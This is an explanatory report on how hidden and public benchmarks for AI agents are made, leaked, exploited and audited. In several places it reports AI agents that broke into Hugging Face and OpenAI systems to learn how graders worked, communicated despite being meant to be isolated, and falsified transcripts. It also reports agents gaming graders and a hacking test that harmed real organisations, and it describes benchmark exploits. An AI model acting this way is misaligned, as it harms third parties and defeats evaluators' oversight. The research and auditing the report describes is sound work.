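In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the grader worked rather than to steal answers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*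 (2026) reports that on July 19, agents also broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models.

Evaluators who keep a grader secret therefore have to protect it from the agent as well as from the developer. A confidentiality agreement may restrain a company, but it doesn't stop an agent from searching the test system for the grader. Training may encourage such searches. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

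When the grader is kept secret, an agent can also act on a wrong guess about it. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read in the benchmark's published paper and code that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's own version did not include that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

An evaluator can keep the grader on a separate machine and monitor the network from outside the test. The agent's transcript is not enough to show that the barriers held. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

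## How far scores fall on environments the developers have not seen

If leaks and practice raise an agent's score on published environments, the agent should do worse on environments its developer has never seen. Evaluators can check this by running the agent on a public set and a hidden set, then subtracting the hidden score from the public one. The difference can be misleading, because one set may be harder than the other.

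### Separating exposure from difficulty

Suppose a new model solves 60% of the public tasks and 40% of the hidden ones. The 20-point gap has two parts:

public score − hidden score = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty.

One way to separate the effects of difficulty and exposure is to test an older model whose training ended before either set of tasks existed. It cannot have learned the public tasks in training, so any gap between its public and hidden scores should come from difficulty alone. If the older model scores 45% on the public tasks and 35% on the hidden ones, and the new model's gap is 20 points, difficulty accounts for about 10 of those points and exposure may account for the other 10.

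This calculation assumes that the difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be false. Suppose 45% of the public tasks are easy, 15% are medium and the rest are too hard for either model, while the hidden set has 35% easy and 5% medium tasks. An older model that solves only the easy tasks scores 45% on the public set and 35% on the hidden set. A newer one that also solves the medium tasks scores 60% and 40%. Differences in difficulty can therefore produce the same four scores as before without any exposure.

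The estimate also changes if difficulty lowers scores by a constant proportion. The older model's hidden score is 78% of its public score, so the new model should score about 47% on the hidden tasks, and exposure would explain only the remaining 7 points of its drop. Neither rule is reliable in general, because in the image recognition tests that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, better models lost fewer points on the new images than weaker models did.

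Chance error in each of the four scores also affects the estimate. With 100 tasks in each set and independent results, the estimate's standard error is about 10 points, as large as the estimate. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the standard error is about 3 points.

A small gap between public and hidden scores can also be misleading, because an agent tuned to the public tasks will do well on hidden tasks that closely resemble them.

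### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the private puzzles in its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, were too similar to the public ones. In both tests, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report on its newer test, describes how a developer could exploit this similarity by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then training on the reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The private puzzles would then resemble ones the model had trained on, even though nobody had leaked them.

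As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 during a test. The model matched colours to numbers (green to 3, magenta to 6) exactly as the ARC puzzles do, although the prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor the colour code. Gemini had evidently learned from ARC material, but the quotation does not show how much this raised its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the hidden games unlike the public ones. The 25 public games are "intentionally easier for both humans and AI" and serve mainly as a demonstration. The 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games use a wider range of rules, with little overlap. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one.

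This makes the hidden games a better test of general ability, but it also makes the raw gap between public and hidden scores harder to interpret. If the hidden games are harder, even an agent that nobody had tuned to the public games should score lower on them. According to the foundation's later testing policy, however, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. If so, the raw gap would understate the effect of exposure.

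Human players could help settle the matter, because people who have seen neither set can serve as the same kind of comparison as the older model. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. The foundation released the results for the public games, which people completed in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). It also tested people on the hidden games, and a comparable figure for those would let outsiders estimate the difference in difficulty without revealing any game. Outsiders also have only total scores for AI models on the hidden sets, according to the entry for *ARC-AGI-3* in a catalogue by Stanford's AIMS lab.

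Exposure to test games can allow a system to score 100% with a method that would be useless in a new game. The foundation demonstrated this by publishing a scaffold that gets a perfect score on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. For this reason, it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

In a less extreme test, the foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose scaffolds using three public games, then ran those scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Results varied widely between games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

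The Duke scaffold worked on one unfamiliar game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35. Neither was among the original three games. The foundation uses these two examples to conclude that success on known games does not carry over to unknown ones, but they show only that it does not always carry over. Difficulty may partly explain the different results, since 6 of 12 people in the human study completed TR87 but only 2 of 14 completed BP35.

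### Near-perfect scores on hidden games

Scores on the semi-private games rose from below 1% to 100% within eight months. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores jumped in September with GPT-6 Astra, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

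| Date | Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard scaffold, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much like the set-up OpenAI argued for in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

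The scaffold and the amount of reasoning testers allow can affect a score more than exposure is likely to. On the same hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 99.9% depending on these settings. Comparing a public score from one set-up with a hidden score from another therefore can't show the effect of exposure.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, so its score there could be at most 0.1 points lower than on the public games with the same settings. With the standard scaffold, the gap could be up to 37.3 points. At the launch in March, models did so badly on the hidden games that a small difference in difficulty could not have shown up in their scores.

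An agent that scores near-perfectly on hidden games cannot merely have memorised the public ones. It could still have trained on large numbers of similar games, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. The hidden games could also have leaked, since OpenAI's earlier models had already played the same semi-private games on the company's computers. In the transcripts that ARC Prize discusses, GPT-6 Astra works out rules and records them in a compact notation of its own, which looks more like learning than recall, but these examples come from public games.

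Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition, which uses the fully private games, with a score of 72.56%. Entrants had to use models that run offline on limited hardware, so the difference between that score and 100% does not measure leakage from the semi-private set.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, the software repair test by Deng and colleagues, has two unpublished parts that differ from the public part in different ways, so each allows a different comparison. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each solved about 23% of the 731 public problems. On the 276 unpublished problems from start-up companies, Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 18% and GPT-5 about 15%. Deng and colleagues reported no scores for the other unpublished part, which has 858 held-out problems.

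The standard error of each gap is about 3 percentage points, so GPT-5's drop of about 8 points is unlikely to be chance, while Claude Opus 4.1's drop of about 5 points is less certain. The public problems come from open-source projects, whose code the models may have seen in training, but a start-up's code may also be harder to understand or have worse documentation, so neither drop can be attributed to exposure alone. Testing an older model would help separate these explanations only if its training had ended before the public fixes appeared.

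The held-out problems also come from open-source projects, so they are probably more similar to the public problems, but models may have seen their code in training too. Lower scores on the held-out problems would suggest tuning on the public set. Equal scores would be only weak evidence against contamination, because training on open-source code could have raised both.

### Showing agents the grader's code

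An experiment can avoid unequal difficulty by giving otherwise identical agents different access to the same test. Ai, Liu and colleagues did this in *Where Autonomy Belongs* in November 2026, using three systems that evolve programs. In such a system, an AI agent writes a program, a grader scores it, and the higher-scoring programs become starting points for further attempts.

The task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The original grader used five fixed signals. In the exposed setting, the agents could read the grader's code, including the part that generates the signals, and their prompts pointed them to it. In the protected setting, the prompts forbade reading the code, and the software blocked attempts to open the files. Agents in both settings received scores while they worked.

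Ai and colleagues then ran each final program on two sets of signals that no agent had seen. One set had 25 signals of the same five types, and the other had 20 signals from a broader distribution, with five additional types, different lengths and new kinds of noise. The programs came from CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and the researchers' own system, EvoTrias.

| System | Grader's code | Original signals | New signals, same types | New distributions |
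|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Exposure raised the original score by 0.093 on average. The average gain fell to about 0.052 on new signals of the same types and to 0.009 on the new distributions. That last average combines a gain of 0.066 for CORAL with one agent and a loss of 0.020 for each of the other two systems.

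The exposed programs scored 0.083 lower on the new distributions than on the original signals. The protected programs, which were written without sight of the grader, scored about the same on both, with an average rise of 0.002. Since the new signals were not noticeably harder for the protected programs, exposure to the grader accounts for practically the whole drop.

One of the exposed programs, for example, first identified which of the five original types a signal belonged to, then applied a procedure tuned to that type. According to a comment in the code, the agent had tuned these procedures "against the grader's fixed seeds", the numbers that determine the random noise. The program also set its last output value to make one of the grader's penalties zero. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the new distributions. A protected program estimated the noise level from each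 signal, and its score rose slightly, from 0.719 to 0.730.

Reading the grader can also help legitimately, because the code shows what counts as a good result. This may be why CORAL with one agent kept about half of its advantage on the new distributions. An evaluator could provide the same help by publishing the scoring rule and keeping the test signals secret.

The experiment covered one task, with three runs per setting, so its smaller differences are uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, EvoTrias averaged 0.760 on the original signals with a protected grader, compared with 0.733 here. If two averages for the same system can differ by 0.027, the two losses of 0.020 may be chance. The rise of 0.093 on the original signals is less likely to be chance, because all three systems showed a large increase.

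Ai and colleagues also tried a second task, fitting 26 circles into a square, where exposure changed the score by less than 1%. One would expect a small change when the task is a single known problem, because the program is graded only on how well it fits those 26 circles and doesn't need to work for any other number.

### Smaller gaps in contests

The ARC-AGI-3 competition allows a rough comparison between two hidden sets. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the leaderboard Kaggle showed during the contest. The winning score in the final was 72.56, so if the same submission counted there, it lost at least 3 points. A difference in difficulty between the sets, or choosing the best of several submissions, could easily explain a drop of that size.

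Frieder's agent also had little opportunity to overfit to particular games, because it did not train on the test games. It tested ideas about each game's rules with short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs. Scores should fall less on unfamiliar games when an agent learns most of what it needs during the test than when its developer has written the strategy in advance.

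Results from a very small hidden set can establish little. In an earlier contest, in the summer of 2025, the foundation let developers practise on three preview games and judged their agents on three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, an early agent from Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Each hidden game counted for a third of the score, so the ranking could depend on whether an agent happened to suit one of them.

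StochasticGoose learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often, taking 255,964 actions in total. The foundation acknowledged that some preview games were too easy to beat with random moves. Hiding the games prevented entrants from memorising them but did not make random moves less effective.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) identifies the three hidden games as sp80, lp85 and as66. The first two are now in the public set, so developers can practise on them, and a new agent's score on them is no longer comparable with StochasticGoose's.

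## What goes unnoticed when a test is secret

Hiding a test's environments stops developers from tuning agents to them, but it does not make the test correct. A grader that accepts wrong answers inflates scores whether it is secret or published. Researchers have found many such faults by examining agent benchmarks with published code.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

After reviewing 17 popular agent benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates two conditions, both of which a trustworthy score requires:

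- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Shortcuts break this condition, and so do impossible tasks.
- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A set of tests that passes a wrong patch breaks this condition.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting of results, and eight included no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

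In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that scored 50% and passed all of these tasks would have completed only 19% of the tasks where the request was allowed (12 of every 62).

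The table lists some of the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured. The last column shows the least access an outsider would probably have needed to notice each fault.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score | Access needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high | Submitting an agent that does nothing |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and its AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high | Submitting an agent that gives stock answers |
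| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100 points too high | A command line on the agent's machine |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The grader varies the numbers in its test data, but not the data's shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high | The submitted programs, to run on other data |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed, so the grader looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low | Transcripts, with the grade for each task |
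| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a "SLEEP" command in the database log, even if the command never ran | 32.5 points too high | Transcripts, with the grade for each task |

Each of these faults could in principle be detected without the grader's code. Zhu and colleagues found another fault in CVE-Bench through trial runs, when agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. The agents were supposed to make the target website contact a server, but they could reach that server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

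Access to the code still makes flaws much easier to find. Anyone who reads KernelBench's grader can see that it never changes the shape of the data, but without the code they would have to think of trying other shapes. SWE-Lancer keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, and it is easy to miss that an agent can replace the contents without the password.

The limits on submissions that protect a hidden test also make it harder for outsiders to find its faults. An outsider may need to make many odd submissions and see a separate result for each task. A developer would want the same access in order to overfit to the test, so an evaluator has reason to refuse it to both.

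### An automated auditor

BenchJack, the fault-finding tool in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automates the search for exploitable faults. It directs a coding agent through a benchmark's code in three steps:

1. The agent maps how the evaluation works, including where the grader reads anything that the tested agent could have changed.
2. It checks the code for eight classes of flaw, such as answers left within the agent's reach or a grader that runs text written by the agent.
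3. It writes an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, then runs and improves it. The exploit has to use the benchmark's official entry point, and can rely only on what an agent could see and do during a real run.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits scored close to 100% on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked mainly on one group of tasks because the tasks vary so much.

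The exploits confirm the most serious flaws, but the total of 219 depends partly on what the tool counts as a flaw. The total is also a poor measure of how wrong the scores could be. Most flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can distort the scores more than dozens that each affect one.

Flaws also differ in how easily an outsider can find them without the code. On many WebArena tasks, an agent can pass by always giving the same reply, a list of the numbers from 0 to 999 followed by "yes", "no" and a few other words. Anyone allowed to submit an agent could discover this. In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 programming tasks, the agent can write its own score into the file from which the evaluator later reads the result. An outsider could find this by exploring the agent's machine. AgentBench's flaw is much harder to find from outside.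 Its grader runs any answer that begins and ends with square brackets as code, so one answer can switch off the comparison for all later tasks. An outsider who hadn't seen the grader's code would have little reason to try this.

In one of the ten benchmarks, publication itself caused the fault. NetArena, a test of managing computer networks, includes 5,000 questions whose answers are in its public code repository, so an agent that can read the repository can look up the answers instead of working them out.

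BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. A second coding agent patches the benchmark, then BenchJack attacks the new version. After one round, the original exploits had almost stopped working, but BenchJack soon found new ones. Only AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks. The researchers continued with these four and, within three rounds, cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

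These four benchmarks had responded best to the first repair, so the result does not apply to all ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after their first patches. The researchers blame basic design choices that small code changes cannot undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a better auditor might find one.

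A fault may go unfixed even after it is published. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that WebArena's grader ignores extra text in an answer, and the version that BenchJack audited in 2026 still had this weakness.

An evaluator with a private test can use BenchJack too, but the researchers ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which sends the code it reads to Anthropic's servers. To keep a grader hidden from AI companies, the evaluator would need to run a capable model on their own machines.

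### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's scaffold

A scaffold can distort a score even when the tasks and grader are sound. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of wordless puzzle games. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that much of the model's confusion came from two features of the official scaffold.

First, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

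| Model | Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The fair comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's two public scores, since only the settings changed. Its 38.3% does not show that it beat Claude Opus 5, because the official scores come from the semi-private games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, and Claude Opus 5 did not have OpenAI's settings.

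In reply, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that every customer of a company's API can use, as long as the foundation reports the settings and costs, even though different settings for different companies raise "a potential parity issue". The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

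According to The Decoder, the foundation made its original choice because it wanted to measure the model's own general intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who build scaffolds. It still believes that a truly general AI should succeed with a minimal scaffold. But since testing GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize has reported results both with its standard scaffold and with the provider adapter, which uses each company's own memory features. The standard score shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter score shows how well each performs with the tools its developer designed for it.

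The September results support OpenAI's point that memory matters, at least for its own models. Using the adapter, with reasoning set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best score on the standard scaffold.

OpenAI could make its case because the foundation had published the scaffold's code, 25 of the games, and recordings of models playing them. OpenAI became interested after ARC Prize analyzed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that models could win a level without learning the rules well enough for the next one. OpenAI saw similar problems in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of the trouble to lost memory. Its experiment did not include the two older models, so it cannot show how much of their failure had the same cause.

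Other researchers could have run the same experiment, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains how to install the foundation's software, choose a model and record its games. They didn't need to see the 110 hidden games, because the disagreement was about the scaffold. If the foundation had published only the 7.8% score, outsiders could not have told a weak model from one that kept losing its memory. They did need the foundation's help to find out whether memory also mattered on the hidden games, which the foundation showed with GPT-6 Astra.

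Published details also let a journalist correct a misleading comparison. News reports, including one by The Next Web, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also published by The Next Web, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Astra's score came from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold.

Readers can find other discrepancies in the same way. The foundation's testing policy limits each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but its published costs for GPT-6 Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791. The policy may be out of date, or the foundation may count runs differently.

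### Who paid for the test, and who saw it

When outsiders cannot inspect a test, they have to trust the people who run it, so it matters who pays those people. The best-known dispute over such funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. FrontierMath is not mainly a test of agents, but the same questions arise.

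OpenAI paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test. In response to critics, Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. It said it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

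In January 2025, Epoch AI described a further safeguard, a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI could still study the questions, although its access does not show that it trained on them. Outsiders needed to know what the contract allowed to learn about this access, because they could not have inferred it from the scores or the problems.

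Companies that run private leaderboards may have a different conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues warn that a company might shape a secret test to favour its clients if it also sells them access or advice. They are particularly concerned about Scale AI, which both supplies training data and ranks models. If its staff write similar tasks for the training data and the test, a client's model could have practised the test's style even if nobody leaked a question. Truong and colleagues do not measure any such advantage. To do so, an outsider would have to compare the test with the client's training data, and both are usually secret.

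The ARC Prize Foundation has also announced donations from AI laboratories whose models it might test. It says the donations do not influence its testing. In its policy, the foundation promises to name all donors and give them no special access to the hidden games. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing it. Three academics review the policy but not every result. Outsiders can check the list of donors but must rely on the foundation and its reviewers for the rest.

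### The case for confidential audits

Defenders of secrecy can reply that auditors can check an unpublished test under a confidentiality agreement. The US standards institute NIST keeps the images for its face recognition tests secret, often even after a test has ended. Truong and colleagues attribute the trust in these tests to NIST's clear procedures, detailed public reports and lack of a commercial stake.

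Publication also helps people who want to cheat. The BenchJack paper prints a short file that makes SWE-bench report a pass for every test. The maintainers can use the file to repair the grader, but a developer can use it to raise a score, and a future model may learn the exploit from the paper. If the fault lies in the benchmark's basic design, the exploit may keep working as long as people use the benchmark.

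Some researchers would instead publish everything. Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators should deal with contamination by continually adding new tasks, because any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favour those with privileged access. This is feasible when computers generate the tasks, but expensive when experts have to write and check each one.

One weakness of confidential audits is that the evaluator chooses the auditors and may decide what they can publish. A single review can also miss a lot. Software engineers checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but a later audit found serious faults in more than half of a sample of difficult ones. Other groups can check a public benchmark for faults that the first review missed, without asking permission.

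Zhu and colleagues and the BenchJack team examined only benchmarks whose code they could read, so their studies cannot show whether public tests have more faults than secret ones.

### Reproduction, replication and audit

Outsiders can check a published result in at least three ways, and secrecy affects each one differently.

Exact reproduction means running the same agent in the same environments, with the same settings, to see whether it gets a similar score. This requires the environments, the grader, the scaffold and the same version of the model, so the evaluator can reproduce a score from hidden environments but outsiders cannot. Reproduction would help explain an odd result on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra, using the standard scaffold, scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". The foundation bases each score on a single run, so the difference could be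 chance. Outsiders can repeat such a comparison on the public games but not on the semi-private ones.

Independent replication means building new environments to the same design and checking whether the finding still holds. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet by collecting new images using the original procedure. Researchers don't need to see the hidden environments to do this, but they do need to know what the test measures and how its creators made, selected and scored the tasks. If the design is secret too, they can't replicate the finding closely.

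A failed replication can be hard to interpret, because the new environments may be easier or harder than the old ones. Average scores on small sets also vary a lot by chance. Suppose an agent's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The difference between its averages on two independent sets of 55 games would then have a standard error of about 7.6 points (40 × √(2/55)), so even a gap of 14 points could be due to chance.

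In an audit, someone inspects the original environments, the grader, or the records of who had access to them. Outsiders can audit a secret test only if the evaluator lets them in.

Replication cannot replace an audit. Researchers who rebuilt τ-bench from a description of its rules might copy the faulty rule that lets an agent pass by doing nothing. If they rebuilt SWE-Lancer, they might store the test files somewhere safer and never learn that agents could overwrite the originals. Researchers could even have reproduced o3's FrontierMath score perfectly without learning that OpenAI had access to the solutions.

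## What laboratories, evaluators and laws disclose about agent tests

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's tests and results. Some companies also publish risk reports arguing that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Both rely partly on agent tests that outsiders cannot run, so readers have to judge the results from the details that the company or its evaluators disclose.

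### Agent tests in safety documents

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, wrote a summary for the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It assessed how well the model could do AI research. According to METR (2026), most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests through the API over ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

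The summary names the tests. In one, Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so outsiders can at least study the original.

Three months earlier, METR had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without building more hard tasks. METR thought Mythos 5 roughly matched the existing trend. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this view, but readers cannot check that evidence themselves.

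Companies and evaluators have disclosed much more about tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the agent went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported the incident in August 2026, and in October it and Anthropic each published a longer investigation. Anthropic's covers all nine transcripts, one of them in detail. Readers need the test conditions to interpret the result, because if the network had been closed, the agent could not have harmed anyone outside it.

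Some claims concern models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called "Model 2". Even if Anthropic published every environment it used, outsiders couldn't run Model 2 in them. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Outsiders would need the transcripts to look for signs of it.

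The same report contains admissions that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Even when an environment is public, readers may not know how a tester used it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

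They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older tests without agents. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was complete. A paper's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | Information required | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
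| Identity | Version, tasks used, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact copy of the environment | 0.44 | Does not apply |
| Inference | Model, sampling settings, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Types of failure, with a count of each | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

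AgentBench had the highest score of the eight agent benchmarks, 0.70, partly because its paper counts five ways a run can end. SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest, 0.20. None of the eight papers reported what its runs cost. Without the cost, a reader may not know whether an agent's score came from one attempt per task or the best of a thousand.

The gap in the harness field affects even fully public tests. Evaluators often package an environment as a container image, a file that holds the software the agent will use. Several papers identify the image by a tag, a name the publisher can later attach to a different image. None of these papers gives a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. Someone who follows the published instructions a year later may therefore run a different environment without noticing.

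The harness field, which only the agent papers have, raises their average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite. In their figures, the field averages 0.44, compared with 0.38 overall, and without it the agent papers' average would fall to 0.36. The low scores for cost and failures matter more.

The exact scores are uncertain because one person did all the scoring in a single pass and did not always apply the rules consistently. For example, the SWE-bench paper states its sampling method and that it made one attempt per problem. The same disclosures earned AgentBench full marks for inference, but SWE-bench received half marks because its paper did not name the software that ran one of the models, a detail AgentBench's paper also omitted. With full marks for inference, SWE-bench would have scored 0.30. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks, and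 later reports of scores on them may disclose more, especially about scaffolds.

The researchers found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions, so they recommend that the testing software record these details automatically.

In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting developers' safety tests for chemical and biological danger. Under STREAM, a developer should report a sample question, the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty in the score and a comparison with human performance. Developers can provide nearly all of this without releasing the test. A similar standard for agents would also need to cover the details in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's harness field.

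### Reasons for withholding

The need to prevent contamination and overfitting justifies hiding tasks and answers only for as long as the test is in use.

Another reason to keep a test secret is that its content may be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon needs an answer key, and an accurate key is partly a set of instructions. A hacking test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. The transcript of a successful run can be more dangerous than the task, because it records every step. Retiring the test doesn't remove the danger, although an attack on software becomes less useful once most users have installed a fix. Evaluators must keep this material from potential attackers, but they can still show it to a government body or a vetted expert. The danger is no reason to hide the number of tasks, the scoring method or who ran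 the test.

Companies also withhold information, such as how they train their models and what it costs, for commercial reasons. Sometimes they add that the information could speed up their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

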